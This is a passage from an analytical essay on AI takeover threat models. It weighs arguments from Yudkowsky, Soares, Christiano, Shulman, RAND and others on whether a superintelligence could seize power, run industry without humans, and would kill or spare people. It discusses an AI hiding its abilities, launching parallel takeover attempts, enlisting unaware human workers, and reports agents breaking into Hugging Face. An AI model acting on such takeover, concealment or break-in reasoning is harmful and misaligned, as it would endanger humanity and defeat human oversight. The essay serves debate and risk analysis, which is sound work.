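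So far, real people have been more alert than that. METR published its findings on the break-in by OpenAI's agents the month after it happened. But Yudkowsky and Soares offer Sable's route as an illustration, and blocking that route would not block all the others.

### Experiments and factories

Kraus also objects more generally that intelligence is not the same as power. An AI that has designed a new machine still has to test it and then mass-produce it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would run better simulations and learn more from data that people already have. They say it would also design its machines to work even where it was unsure of the details, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. MIRI adds that it would probably favour very small machines, because they can do experiments and build things much faster than large ones. Kraus accepts that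 all this could save a lot of time, but doubts that it would make self-copying factories easy to invent, especially for an AI that was only moderately superhuman.

JS Denain and Anson Ho think hardly anyone has tried to estimate how long superhuman AIs would take to develop powerful new technologies. In Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), they accept that AIs doing AI research could plausibly leave human experts far behind in a short time. But they question predictions about how quickly those AIs could then build other things. For example, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, expects a population of superhuman AIs to develop molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Denain and Ho object that nobody can know this without working out how hard those things are to build. They want researchers to pick one technology, state how many AIs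 there are, how fast they think and what equipment they control, and then estimate how long it would take to build.

Some people object that we can't predict what a superintelligence would do, but Denain and Ho reply that we often don't have to. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could develop nanotechnology in a few years, a billion cleverer ones could too. If the expert-level AIs probably couldn't, the argument would narrow to what the cleverer ones could do that they could not.

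Denain and Ho know of only one public attempt at such a calculation. Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system that an economy with plenty of robot labour could build, and found that it could double in size in a matter of weeks. At one doubling every three weeks, it would grow a billionfold in under two years. But Binder assumes that the robots already exist. The successful forecasts that Denain and Ho cite took much longer to come true. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. Arthur C. Clarke's forecast of communications satellites was about 19 years early. These were human projects, and AIs might have finished them much sooner, but nobody has shown whether they would have needed months or decades. Yudkowsky's scenario therefore remains possible, but this evidence gives him little basis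 for confidence about its timing.

### Who would run the power stations?

AI Impacts, a research group, published a blog post objecting to the scenario in *AGI Ruin* on the grounds that the AIs would not last long if everyone died tomorrow. People run the power grid and make its spare parts. The chips in data centres last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the heads of engineers. An AI could try to learn all of it, but it couldn't be sure it had succeeded without practising. People would notice an AI manufacturing its own chips much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals.

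An AI that killed everyone before it could look after itself would therefore probably be killing itself too. This could still happen if the AI miscalculated or didn't care about the future, but an AI that didn't care would also have less reason to seize power, as the post points out. A commenter complains that the post includes no attempt to solve the problem from the AI's side, and so misses obvious partial solutions. The commenter agrees that the AI would need people for some time, and thinks the interesting question is how long.

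In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee differ widely on when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra defines "self-sufficient AI" as AIs that could keep increasing their own numbers if every human died, which would require them to run everything from the mines to the chip factories. She thinks AIs could hardly drive humanity fully extinct without this ability, and that they will more likely than not have it within 10 years. Lee, a journalist who has written about robots and self-driving cars, gives a median of 50 years. He puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within 20 years, and the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 per cent.

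Lee's main evidence is how slowly working machines spread. Six years ago he visited a university where small robots delivered lunch and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company that makes them has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He also thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra expects companies to train AIs on what those workers know, because automating their jobs would be profitable. She thinks a sufficiently intelligent AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

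Manufacturers now make thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and Lee thinks replacing people would take 100 million to a billion good ones. Going from 10,000 a year to 100 million a year takes a little over 13 doublings. At one doubling a year, that would take about 13 years, which is within the 10 to 20 years Lee allows for going from a good prototype to mass use. If AIs could cut the doubling time to two months, it would take a little over two years. Lee doubts that the 10 to 20 years have begun, because today's robots have clumsy hands and break down too often.

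An AI could manage with fewer robots if people worked for it. Lee agrees that an AI could run a whole society by giving instructions to workers who wear cameras and earpieces, perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace them. Cotra suggests that a few thousand people might be enough, alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions of people or more, because the work is spread across the planet, and he hopes that they would refuse. But they might not realise there was anything to refuse, because companies already want to automate mines and factories, and a patient AI could help them do it.

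Even Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, who expects a rapid takeover, thinks that once AGI exists in data centres, the main limit on its influence will be physical bodies and infrastructure, according to a summary by Rodriguez. Cotra thinks a superintelligence could do without robots by developing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. That would be quick only if nanotechnology is quick to invent.

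### Killing the last few thousand

In 2025 researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, published a study of whether AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led it, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They tried to disprove this by examining how an AI might exploit nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. They asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try.

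The team concluded that nuclear war and ordinary climate change would most likely leave survivors, even if an AI launched every warhead in the world or accelerated the warming. They judged engineered pandemics a plausible threat, although an AI would still have to deal with communities that cut themselves off. Deliberate heating far beyond ordinary climate change could also, in principle, leave people nowhere to live. They thought that extinction by any of these means could not happen by accident and would be immensely difficult to bring about.

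Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and even one that killed 99.9999 per cent would leave about 8,300.

RAND's team also listed what an AI would need to succeed. It would have to make extinction its objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help, and hide its actions for long enough. It would also have to keep operating without human support, because killing the survivors would take further work after society had collapsed. The team thought the attempt would fail if any one of these were missing. They added that someone could plausibly build an AI that had them all, perhaps without meaning to.

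The first item on that list is doubtful, since MIRI expects that an AI's industry could make the planet unlivable as a side effect. The study is more informative about attempts to kill everyone in a single campaign. People who hide for long enough may outlast a plague or a war, but an AI that had already won would still be there when they came out. A contributor to the discussion of *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to the study, points out that after humans lost control there would be "no hurry", because the AI could have billions of years to carry out its plans. Scattered survivors make a sudden extinction much harder, but they would be much less of an obstacle to an AI that ruled the planet and wanted them dead.

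### Attempts that fail

The first AI that tries to take over may not be very good at it. If it failed in public, governments might finally act. *Preparing for a warning shot* notes that early writers on AI safety, particularly Yudkowsky and Bostrom, expected the world to go from apparent safety to defeat without much warning. It argues that this assumption looks weaker now that AI has developed so unevenly.

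MIRI argues that a superintelligence would hide its abilities until it could win, and could prepare many takeover attempts at once, of which only one has to work. Suppose each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success and a 20 per cent chance of getting the AI caught and shut down. If the AI makes one attempt after another until it either wins or gets caught, it wins one time in five. If it launches twenty independent attempts at once, before anyone can respond, at least one succeeds 64 per cent of the time. Real attempts would not be independent, though, because people who discovered one might find the others, and twenty plots are harder to keep secret than one. Waiting is also risky, because the company might replace the AI with a newer model that has different goals, so a misaligned AI might have to act before it was ready.

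Other AIs might also hinder a misaligned AI. Kraus expects that billions of capable AI agents could exist by the time a true superintelligence appears, and some might help people resist it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those agents on our side either, and that they could make a deal with each other that left humans out. Kraus answers that alignment might not have to be perfect to prevent collusion on that scale, so the disagreement again depends on how hard alignment is.

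Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that failures would teach people much. In *Will there be warning shots?*, also from the online supplement, they argue that any AI clumsy enough to fail in public would be much weaker than the one they fear. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet. People might also draw the wrong lesson, for example that AI needs to be cleverer to make fewer mistakes. After a fire killed the Apollo 1 crew in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the probable cause because they understood the spacecraft. AI developers, who don't understand their systems nearly as well, usually retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare. COVID did not lead the world to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous, although scientists were still debating whether a laboratory leak had caused it.

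The writer Gwern, quoted in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, gives a different reason for doubt, which is that people can interpret the same event as a warning shot or as a minor bug. One reaction to an incident in July 2026 partly supports this. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, a contributor to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) argued that the break-in shouldn't be too surprising, since tests had already shown that models could do such things.

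People did respond to the warnings. That summer more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. Clark introduced their statement in his newsletter with the line "After the warning shots come the pleas". In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares had called the world's response to earlier incidents "a collective shrug". That no longer seems fair, although the companies have kept releasing stronger models. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a minor disaster could lead to a ban if officials had one ready, so failed attempts offer real but unreliable protection.

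### Sudden death or slow takeover

To kill everyone without warning, an AI would have to prepare in secret, reach every person on Earth at nearly the same time, and be able to run its own industry the next day. No known physics rules this out, but it would take either nanotechnology that nobody knows how to build or an automated economy that doesn't exist yet. It is hard to see how an AI would have either soon after AGI.

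A slow takeover would need much less than a sudden one. An AI could make itself useful, let people build its robots and power plants, and gradually take charge of more of the economy and the armed forces. The need for experiments, factories and human workers would delay it but wouldn't prevent it. People could be living fairly normally when they lost the ability to switch the AI off, and extinction might follow years later.

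That would be just as bad for the people who died, but the arrival of AGI and the end of humanity would be separate events. If AGI arrived today, Cotra's forecast would allow up to about ten years before AIs could do without people, and Lee's about fifty. Yudkowsky could reply that the delay makes no difference if the AI has already secured its victory. But an AI that still relies on people to repair its power stations has not secured victory, because those people could stop work or cut the power if they found out what it was doing.

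## Why would an AI that had already won kill people?

An AI that has taken over no longer needs to defeat anyone, so it isn't obvious why it would kill the people who are left. Nate Soares gives the standard answer in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He assumes the AI is "truly indifferent" to humans and all other sentient life, meaning it neither wants them dead nor minds if they die. He argues that this indifference alone would lead it to kill everyone.

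### Fuel, sunlight and rivals

Soares's first reason is that people, and the plants and animals they live on, contain matter and energy that an AI could put to other uses. Some people reply that the asteroids and the Sun contain far more. Soares answers that the AI can use the Sun and also burn all the living matter on Earth, as long as burning it yields more energy than collecting it takes.

He recalls that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area, but says he hasn't checked the figure for years. If it is right, all life on Earth holds about ten days' worth of the sunlight that reaches the planet. The whole Sun emits that much energy in less than half a millisecond. Soares's argument can still hold, because a tiny head start might let the AI's space probes reach a few more galaxies before the expansion of the universe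 carries them out of range. An AI indifferent to humans has no reason to give up even one of those galaxies.

The AI could also kill people indirectly. To capture most of the Sun's energy, it might surround the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of solar collectors, and Earth would lose its sunlight and freeze. Venus alone has enough material for a shell about two centimetres thick at Mercury's distance from the Sun, although one commenter doubted that the whole solar system had enough to spare.

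Soares's other reason is that people might remain dangerous after losing. Having built one superintelligence, they could build another that might compete with the first. He thinks the first AI would find it easier to kill people than to monitor them all or protect everything it owns from whatever they built next.

This gives the AI a reason to stop people from building computers, which is weaker than a reason to kill them. As another commenter points out, the AI could destroy human technology instead, since people without it would not produce a superintelligence any time soon. Most people would starve without modern farming and transport, but humanity would not go extinct.

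### Waste heat

MIRI describes a third route, in which self-copying machines multiply so fast that their heat and waste products make Earth uninhabitable. In a comment on Soares's essay, Paul Christiano calls this more important and more plausible than the Dyson sphere. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025 that if AIs use the world's resources for their own ends and don't care about us at all, "we tend to die as a side effect".

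By a rough calculation, waste heat from an AI's industry could be enough to kill people. Humanity now uses about 20 trillion watts of power, and Earth absorbs about 6,000 times that much from the Sun. An industry that started at today's size would need between 12 and 13 doublings to give off as much heat as Earth absorbs from sunlight. At one doubling every three weeks, that would take about nine months. Earth would then have to become roughly 50°C hotter to radiate twice as much heat into space, and people would be dying long before it got that hot. Solar panels on the ground couldn't cause this, because they mostly use energy that Earth absorbs anyway, but fusion reactors or power beamed down from space could. MIRI's estimate of "a few months" is therefore not absurd, provided that the AI has such power sources and machines that can double that quickly.

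This is a better argument than the other two because the AI doesn't have to try to harm anyone. People die unless it acts to prevent it. Even Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a takeover would probably leave survivors, agrees in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that if AIs held effectively all power and had no motive to keep humans alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion.

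John Clark Levin (2026) doubts that the deaths would stay accidental. He expects that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight desperately, and that the AI would then either lose or exterminate them to end the threat. People could do little against an AI that held all power, so Levin's point matters most if the machines start to multiply before the AI's victory is complete. In that case, an AI that had planned only to ignore people might kill them deliberately.

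A commenter on one of Yudkowsky's essays argues that killing people might not be worth the effort. The United States could easily occupy Costa Rica, but even the small cost of doing so would exceed the gain. Similarly, an AI might leave people alone because fighting them would be more trouble than their atoms are worth. This is a good reply to the claim that an AI would attack people for raw materials. It doesn't answer the argument that an AI's waste heat would kill people, because in that case the AI saves effort by letting them die. The reply is also weaker for an AI that has already won, since most of the fighting is over.

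### Seventy-seven dollars

Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development argue that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would have no use for Earth. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky responds by calculating how much energy a superintelligence would give up if it left a hole in a Dyson sphere to let sunlight reach Earth.

Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of area πR², where R is its radius, about 6.4 million metres. By the time sunlight has travelled the distance d to Earth, about 150 billion metres, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth's share of the Sun's output is therefore

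πR² ÷ 4πd² = (R ÷ 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky compares this to the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, which he puts at $170 billion. The same share of that fortune is about $77. Arnault could give you $77 without noticing, but he won't do it merely because he is rich.

Several commenters objected that Arnault does give money away. One put his donations at around $100 million, more than a million times $77, so anyone who predicted that such a rich man would spare something for the less fortunate would have been right. Yudkowsky says his point is that Arnault spends money on his own goals, not that he has never done any good. If Arnault spent $77 on each of a series of random things, he would run out of money before he reached three billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that.

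Another commenter reasonably objected that the comparison is unfair because people would only be asking to keep something they already have. Arnault may never think about a particular stranger, but an AI that rebuilds the solar system will affect the people in it, whether or not it gives them much thought. That might make it more likely to have some preference about them. The argument Yudkowsky was attacking still fails, though, because it relied on size alone.

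He is right on that narrow point. He notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so keeping everyone's body running would take 800 billion watts, or about five millionths of the sunlight that falls on Earth. Growing food would take more, since crops waste most of the light they receive. An AI that wanted people to live could therefore spare the energy even in a very small solar system, but without that wish it would have no reason to, however large the solar system was. Yudkowsky writes that the essay answers only the argument from size, and that why an AI would not come to care about people is "a different and longer argument".

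But size matters more than his example suggests if an AI cares even slightly about people. If Earth were all the AI could ever have, leaving the planet to humans would mean giving up everything, and only a strong attachment to them would make it do that. If it can have the whole Sun, leaving Earth its sunlight means giving up one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, and a faint preference might be enough for that. If it can have a hundred billion stars, the share falls to less than one part in a hundred billion billion. A large universe can't make an AI care about people, but it reduces how much the AI has to care for them to survive.

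### The price of sparing everyone

Christiano complains that Soares never says how much an AI would gain by killing people. He guesses the gain is between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources. For comparison, he says a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year for the whole species.

Most of that loss would come from delay. An AI that wanted to keep Earth livable could not let its industry grow there as fast as possible, and Christiano guesses that this would set it back by closer to a month than a year. Greenblatt similarly thinks the delay would probably be under a month and very likely under a year, and that the AI would lose well under a billionth of what it could eventually obtain.

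The loss is so small because a month's delay would permanently deprive the AI only of what moved out of reach during that month, and galaxies move out of reach over billions of years. One month in ten billion years is about one part in 120 billion, which falls inside Christiano's range. He adds that the delay would be hours or days if MIRI were right about how fast a superintelligence could build things, though he finds MIRI's view implausible. So if technology advances as fast as Yudkowsky expects, the AI would lose less by sparing people, although it could also defeat them more easily.

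The AI could use even fewer resources if it saved people without saving their planet. Greenblatt points out that an AI with only a slight motive to spare humans might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping people in a shelter. Scanning their brains and running them as software might take only a trillionth of its resources, or less. Few people would choose either future, but the people in the shelter would be alive. Anyone who thinks a takeover means certain extinction has to explain why an AI wouldn't use even that small a share of its resources to keep people alive.

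Carl Shulman, who agrees with nearly all of Christiano's comment, applies the same reasoning to the danger of a rival AI. Soares had written that killing people would be easier than policing them. Shulman replies that policing them would also take few resources. An AI civilisation could assign several superintelligent guards to every human, using little energy for computing compared with what human bodies use, and the guards could also run the humans' housing and local machinery. Even if each person's guards used ten times as much power as that person's body, eight billion people and their guards would need only about nine trillion watts, or roughly one part in 40 trillion of the Sun's output.

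Shulman's reply succeeds if the AI is firmly in control. Soares could fairly answer that an AI would have to reach that position first, and that people might be able to cause real trouble in the meantime. Christiano agrees that weaker AIs might kill a great many people because they had no other sure way to stop people from fighting back. Fear of a rival is therefore a plausible motive for killing during a takeover and for some time afterwards, but a poor one for an AI that can use the output of a star for security.

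### When a month is expensive

These estimates assume a patient AI with no serious competitors. Greenblatt also considers an impatient AI, one that would lose more than a millionth of everything it values if delayed by a month now. Sparing people would then mean giving up at least a thousand times as much as in his main estimate, and a very weak preference for human survival might not be enough. He adds that such an AI would have less reason to take over, since much of what it wanted might have lost its value by the time it won.

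Competition between AIs could make an AI lose much more by sparing people. If several AIs were racing to claim the solar system, a lead of a few days might give one a much larger share, even though the group would gain almost nothing from the hurry. An AI that slowed down to protect people could lose nearly everything to one that didn't. Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, more likely than an AI that has no rivals and simply doesn't care. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. If he is right, such a race is unlikely, and the low estimates of what an AI would lose by sparing people apply.

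An AI might also want to spare people but neglect to do so. Greenblatt observes that humans and their organisations are bad at acting on very small priorities that take few resources and have little to do with their main work. He thinks an AI running a vast industrial expansion might do better, and considers this kind of neglect plausible but unlikely.

### Not at all, or hardly at all

Let c be the share of its resources that an AI would lose by sparing humanity, and v the largest share it would be willing to give up for that purpose. It spares people if

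v > c

The AI that Soares describes places no value on human survival, so it would let everyone die whether sparing them took a billionth of its resources or a trillionth. But if sparing them took a billionth and the AI valued their survival at only a millionth, it would be willing to give up a thousand times what was needed. Almost any real concern for people's survival would therefore be enough to decide the matter. Christiano notes that, for the same reason, a slight wish to be rid of people would also outweigh the resources at stake.

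Soares accepts that his argument covers only the case where v is zero. After Christiano and Shulman objected, he added a sentence at the top of the essay to make this clearer. He also acknowledged in the comments, "for the third time, with some exasperation", that the case for human extinction needs the further claim that AI is unlikely to care about us at all. The online *Resources for Chapter 5* of the book he later wrote with Yudkowsky also separates the two claims, that an AI could nearly always find something more efficient than humans for whatever it wanted done, and that it probably wouldn't care about humans even slightly.

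Shulman worried that the public hears only the conclusion. When Shulman wrote his comment in 2023, Yudkowsky was telling podcast audiences that a superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Shulman compared this to climate activists claiming that a missed emissions target would soon kill all of humanity. Soares denied misleading anyone and said he thought the survival of a small, confined humanity was unlikely.

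Shulman also thinks "indifferent" leaves out some reasons v could be greater than zero. An AI with no concern for people might still keep them alive because it expected to gain from trade or scientific study, or because it was unsure how other powerful beings would react if it killed them.

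## Would a little concern for humans be enough to save them?

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares claims that getting an AI to care about people even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as solving alignment altogether. Paul Christiano thinks a tiny amount of care might well arise by accident, and that it could be enough to keep people alive because an AI that had taken over would lose so little by sparing them. The two debated this at length in 2023, mostly in the comments on another of Soares's essays.

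### A millionth and a trillionth

Christiano uses "kindness" narrowly, to mean giving some weight to what weaker creatures want simply because they exist and want it. Liking the look of cows in a field doesn't count, since a farmer with that taste might be just as happy with better-looking cows. He measures kindness by the share of its resources an agent would use to help weak creatures get what they want.

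By that measure, Christiano puts humanity well above one millionth. A millionth of world output is a little over $100 million a year, and the ASPCA, an American animal charity, alone spends more than that. He thinks people would pay far more than a trillionth of world output (about $100 a year) for many odd causes, including treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. People do eat cows, but he claims only that they don't kill weaker creatures for arbitrarily small gains.

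He reads Yudkowsky and Soares as giving about a 90 per cent chance that a misaligned AI would be less than one part in a trillion kind. He finds their confidence hard to understand because humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed, are at least a million times kinder than that.

He also expects an AI's preferences to be messy, which gives kindness many chances to get in. If an AI has n separate desires, and each has a chance q of being a kind one, the chance that at least one of them is kind is

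1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Yudkowsky has suggested that training might leave an AI with a hundred desires. If each has a one-in-fifty chance of being kind, the chance that at least one is kind is 87 per cent. If each has a one-in-ten-thousand chance, it is 1 per cent. So having many desires helps a lot if kindness is fairly common among the desires that training produces, and hardly at all if it is very rare. The calculation also assumes that the desires arise independently, which they may not.

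Christiano also argues that training hardly selects against such small amounts of kindness. A model that would give a trillionth of its resources to weak creatures gets practically the same score as one that would give nothing. This removes one reason to expect no kindness, but it doesn't create any. How much an AI ends up with would depend on quirks of how it learns, and he thinks nobody understands those well enough to be nearly certain either way.

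### Why people wince

Yudkowsky argues that human kindness came from a series of accidents that an AI wouldn't share. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their book, he and Soares start with the wince you give when somebody drops a rock on their toe. They guess that early humans needed to predict who was a friend and who was about to betray them. Other people's brains were too complicated to model from scratch but resembled one's own, so humans evolved a shortcut, which was to predict others by pretending to be them. The pretence affects our own feelings, and we wince. An AI has no humanlike brain to use as a template, so it could learn that a dropped rock hurts as just another fact, like the boiling point of water.

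Yudkowsky and Soares think friendship, romantic love and family feeling blurred into general goodwill because our ancestors weren't yet clever enough to handle alliances and kinship by explicit reasoning. Aliens who were better at mathematics might have evolved to help a relative who shared half their descent more than one who shared an eighth, and never come to feel anything for strangers. They think accidents of culture also mattered. In their view, Christianity's belief that all souls are equal before God played a real part in ending most slavery, and they doubt that humanity would have ended it whatever path its culture took. They would be saddened but not shocked if only 1 per cent of alien species cared about outsiders like us, and they think an AI is less likely to care than an alien.

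In an earlier essay, *niceness is unnatural*, Soares also argued that kindness served a purpose for our ancestors that other things could have served. An AI that needs allies, for example, can calculate which ones are worth keeping.

Christiano was replying to a longer list from Yudkowsky, with about ten such accidents, and he drew the opposite conclusion, that a longer list makes it less likely that humans are exceptionally kind. If ten unrelated things each made humans a bit kinder, some other species would probably have ten things of its own. A sum of many independent parts also varies less relative to its average. With ten equal parts, the relative spread is about a third of what it would be with one.

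That works if each accident adds some kindness on its own. If kindness required all ten of them, and each had an even chance of happening, only one species in 1,024 would be kind. Christiano thinks the accidents look like separate contributions, and for some of them he is clearly right. Kindness doesn't depend on Christianity, for example, since Jains in India were refusing to harm animals centuries before it began. Empathy is a harder case, because kindness may require it. One commenter on *niceness is unnatural* points out that machine learning takes easy shortcuts too, so an AI might also come to model others with the machinery it uses for itself. No one knows whether it would then be distressed by their pain.

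Christiano also notes that one can write a similar list for AI. Companies train models to imitate people, most of whom are a little kind, and reward the models for treating people well, or at least for seeming to. Yudkowsky expects such pressures to produce a distorted substitute for kindness, like the human taste for sweeteners. But Christiano points out that Yudkowsky had just explained how weaker pressures of the same sort left humans kind, even in surroundings quite unlike those they evolved in. Christiano accepts that arguments like Yudkowsky's could bring the chance of some kindness down to 50 per cent or somewhat lower, but he calls a figure near zero "a joke".

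### A sample of one

Humans are only one example of a kind species, which is a very small sample. Christiano agrees, but asks what evidence points the other way. One possible argument is that kindness is just one of countless possible preferences, no more likely than a wish to fill the universe with squiggles, so almost no mind should have it. But that reasoning gives the wrong answer for humans, the only case anyone can check, because it implies that they would almost certainly lack kindness.

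Another worry is that predicting AIs will be kind commits the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, named for a man who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. Predicting that AIs would love art would commit it, since we only thought of art because we happen to love it. Christiano answers that every species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would be kind to it, including species with no kindness of their own, so we aren't asking about kindness just because we happen to have it.

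In Soares's paraphrase, Christiano's position is that having seen kindness once, you might start with around a 50 per cent chance that it will appear again. The peculiarities of human history might lower that to 10 per cent, but they shouldn't lower it to 0.1 per cent. This seems a sensible way to reason when people know so little about the question. The main doubt is whether an evolved animal and a trained network are similar enough for kindness in one to be evidence of kindness in the other.

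Christiano found one objection compelling. It holds that evolution shaped human kindness when our ancestors were not very intelligent, and that continued strong selection might have removed it once they were clever enough to notice when kindness didn't benefit them. Companies do continue training AIs after they become clever. Christiano replies that this training removes kindness only if kindness lowers a model's score, but he agrees that enough training on tasks where kindness is a serious handicap would remove it.

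How much that matters depends on what companies train on. Kindness could easily lower an AI's score in a simulated price war, but it makes no difference to a proof in algebra. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on brain-like AI, thinks today's language models behave acceptably mainly because they imitate people. He expects reinforcement learning, which rewards results, to have more influence over time even if training still includes imitation, and he thinks a move to a different approach with no true imitation is more likely. If he is right, one of Christiano's better reasons for expecting some kindness would get weaker, even if no training task punished kindness directly.

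### An improved copy

In his best reply, Soares concedes that an AI is moderately likely to care about something like humans, but he doubts that the people now alive would survive even then.

Soares compares an AI that cares a little about humans to people who want to preserve nature. Given enough power, those people might well remove the parasites that eat their hosts alive and the mosquitoes that kill children, and still call the result nature. An AI that was fond of humans in the same way might alter us until what remained was a facsimile of humanity that suited its tastes, and Soares counts that as killing us. Similarly, the number of horses collapsed when the car arrived, and horses are still around because some people enjoy having them. An AI might enjoy having humans around too, but it would also have to prefer them to anything else it could build out of the same atoms.

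This argument is stronger than the one from indifference because it holds even if keeping humans alive would take very little of the AI's resources. Soares says he might pay $5 to give all the fish in the world what they want, but he wouldn't if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that also led them to grow wiser and learn what friendship is. An AI could likewise set aside a billionth of its resources for humanlike creatures and spend all of it on ones it preferred to us. Humans would survive only if the AI valued them more than any other use of that share.

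Christiano replies that ordinary kindness doesn't work like this. Suppose humans met a weaker species that could talk to them and had wishes about as coherent as ours. If those creatures hated the help they were offered, most people would try to help in some other way. He allows that some utilitarians might go ahead anyway, but he thinks most people would ask the creatures, hear that they didn't want to die, and not kill them.

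Soares then raised a subtler worry. Creatures with inconsistent wishes might agree to every step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the outset, like teenagers who could commit themselves for life to whatever philosophy they hold at fifteen. He thought humans would find it hard to give an alien species power and wisdom in the right order. Christiano answered that an AI could avoid killing everyone without working out what people would want if they were wiser, because some respect for their autonomy would be enough. Another commenter added that an AI afraid of spoiling people's lives could just leave them alone.

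The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has described niceness as a direct response to what others want, so a nice agent has a reason not to kill people simply because they don't want to die. The improved-copy objection succeeds if an AI likes humans as a type, since better specimens might please it more. But it fails if the AI gives weight to the wishes of the particular people who exist, since hardly any of them want to be replaced. Training could produce either attitude or neither, and nothing in the exchange shows which is more common. Soares needs concern for existing people's wishes to be very rare, but he argues mainly that it is one possibility among many. Counting possibilities is as poor a guide to what training produces here as it was for goals in general.

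### Bad futures with people in them

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also from the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares describe different things that an AI's slight concern for "free people getting what they want" might amount to, to argue that very few of them lead to a wonderful future. The table lists their examples, and its last column shows whether humanity would at least survive.

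| What the AI does | What goes wrong | Do people survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Grants any wish, with no safeguards | Somebody wishes for the end of humanity | No |
| Keeps people apart and gives each of them limited wishes | Most ruin their minds or their lives | Yes |
| Builds a small world and satisfies every desire, cruel ones included | Pain and revenge spread | Yes |
| Holds people to the values of the 2020s | The rules chafe as people grow wiser | Yes |
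| Nudges human development towards its own tastes | People turn into something they would have hated | At first |
| Counts nearly every living thing as a person | It builds a paradise for nematodes | Unclear |
| Scans everyone's brain and leaves the copies in a simulation | The first to master it rule until the stars die | Only as software |

Only one of the seven plainly ends in extinction. Another of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, an AI with every human value except the love of novelty, would leave people alive to repeat one perfect day forever. They say that these are illustrations and that they don't expect reality to start down this path at all. They also think it unlikely that even a few happy humans would be kept in a terrarium, but "everyone dies" would be false even if the humans kept there were unhappy.

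They have a better point when they say that desires interfere with one another. An AI's wish to preserve people wouldn't have a small budget of its own, separate from its other wishes, and those other wishes would give the AI reasons to change people. How much this threatens survival depends on the changes. An AI could make people calmer, sterile or unable to build computers and still leave them alive. Soares said during the exchange that it was moving him somewhat towards thinking that an AI with random drives would keep existing humans and warp them instead of killing them.

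In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Soares and Yudkowsky expect a superintelligence to kill us, "but only mostly". It might keep our brains in amber, or a file recording how our atoms were arranged. A species that exists only in a file is extinct in the usual sense. Soares says that most people he meets doubt that a computer copy of their brain would be them, which is one reason he hadn't bothered to mention such outcomes when he said that everyone would die. Christiano agrees that the difference between living people and stored ones matters if an AI is only a trillionth kind, but he doesn't think people would have to die at all if it is a billionth kind.

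An AI might pick up other faint motives besides kindness. One commenter asked why it shouldn't also get a trillionth of its enjoyment from exercising power over others or watching its enemies suffer, and said he might prefer extinction to that risk. Christiano accepts that an AI could care about people in ways that conflict with what they want, and could even want them gone. He doubts that spite would be common, since it wouldn't help a model during training. The commenter replied that spite may come from training AIs against each other or trying to teach them a sense of justice. This objection is a good reason not to read Christiano's argument as a prediction of small utopias. It gives less support to Yudkowsky's claim that humans would go extinct, because an AI that enjoyed ruling over people would need to keep some alive.

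### Care that wears away

An AI might start out with some concern for people and lose it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, expects this to happen as an AI thinks harder about what it values. He compares our idea of kindness to old beliefs about gods. Somebody from an ancient society might be shocked that later people would spend nothing on the spirits that make crops grow. But those people stopped because they no longer thought the spirits were a real thing to care about, not because they had become callous. Habryka thinks an AI could come to see "the preferences of existing weak agents" in the same way. He suspects that he himself, after enough reflection, wouldn't give special consideration to creatures that happened to be alive in 2022.

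Ryan Greenblatt took this to imply that humans who reflected for long enough would choose to end human life and use the resources for something else. He finds that very implausible, at least if the people involved want to go on living. He can imagine giving up his own existence for a better use of resources, but only because he would agree to it. Habryka's comparison is also weak in one respect, since people gave up the spirits because they didn't exist, whereas an AI that looked more closely at humans would find that they exist and object to being killed.

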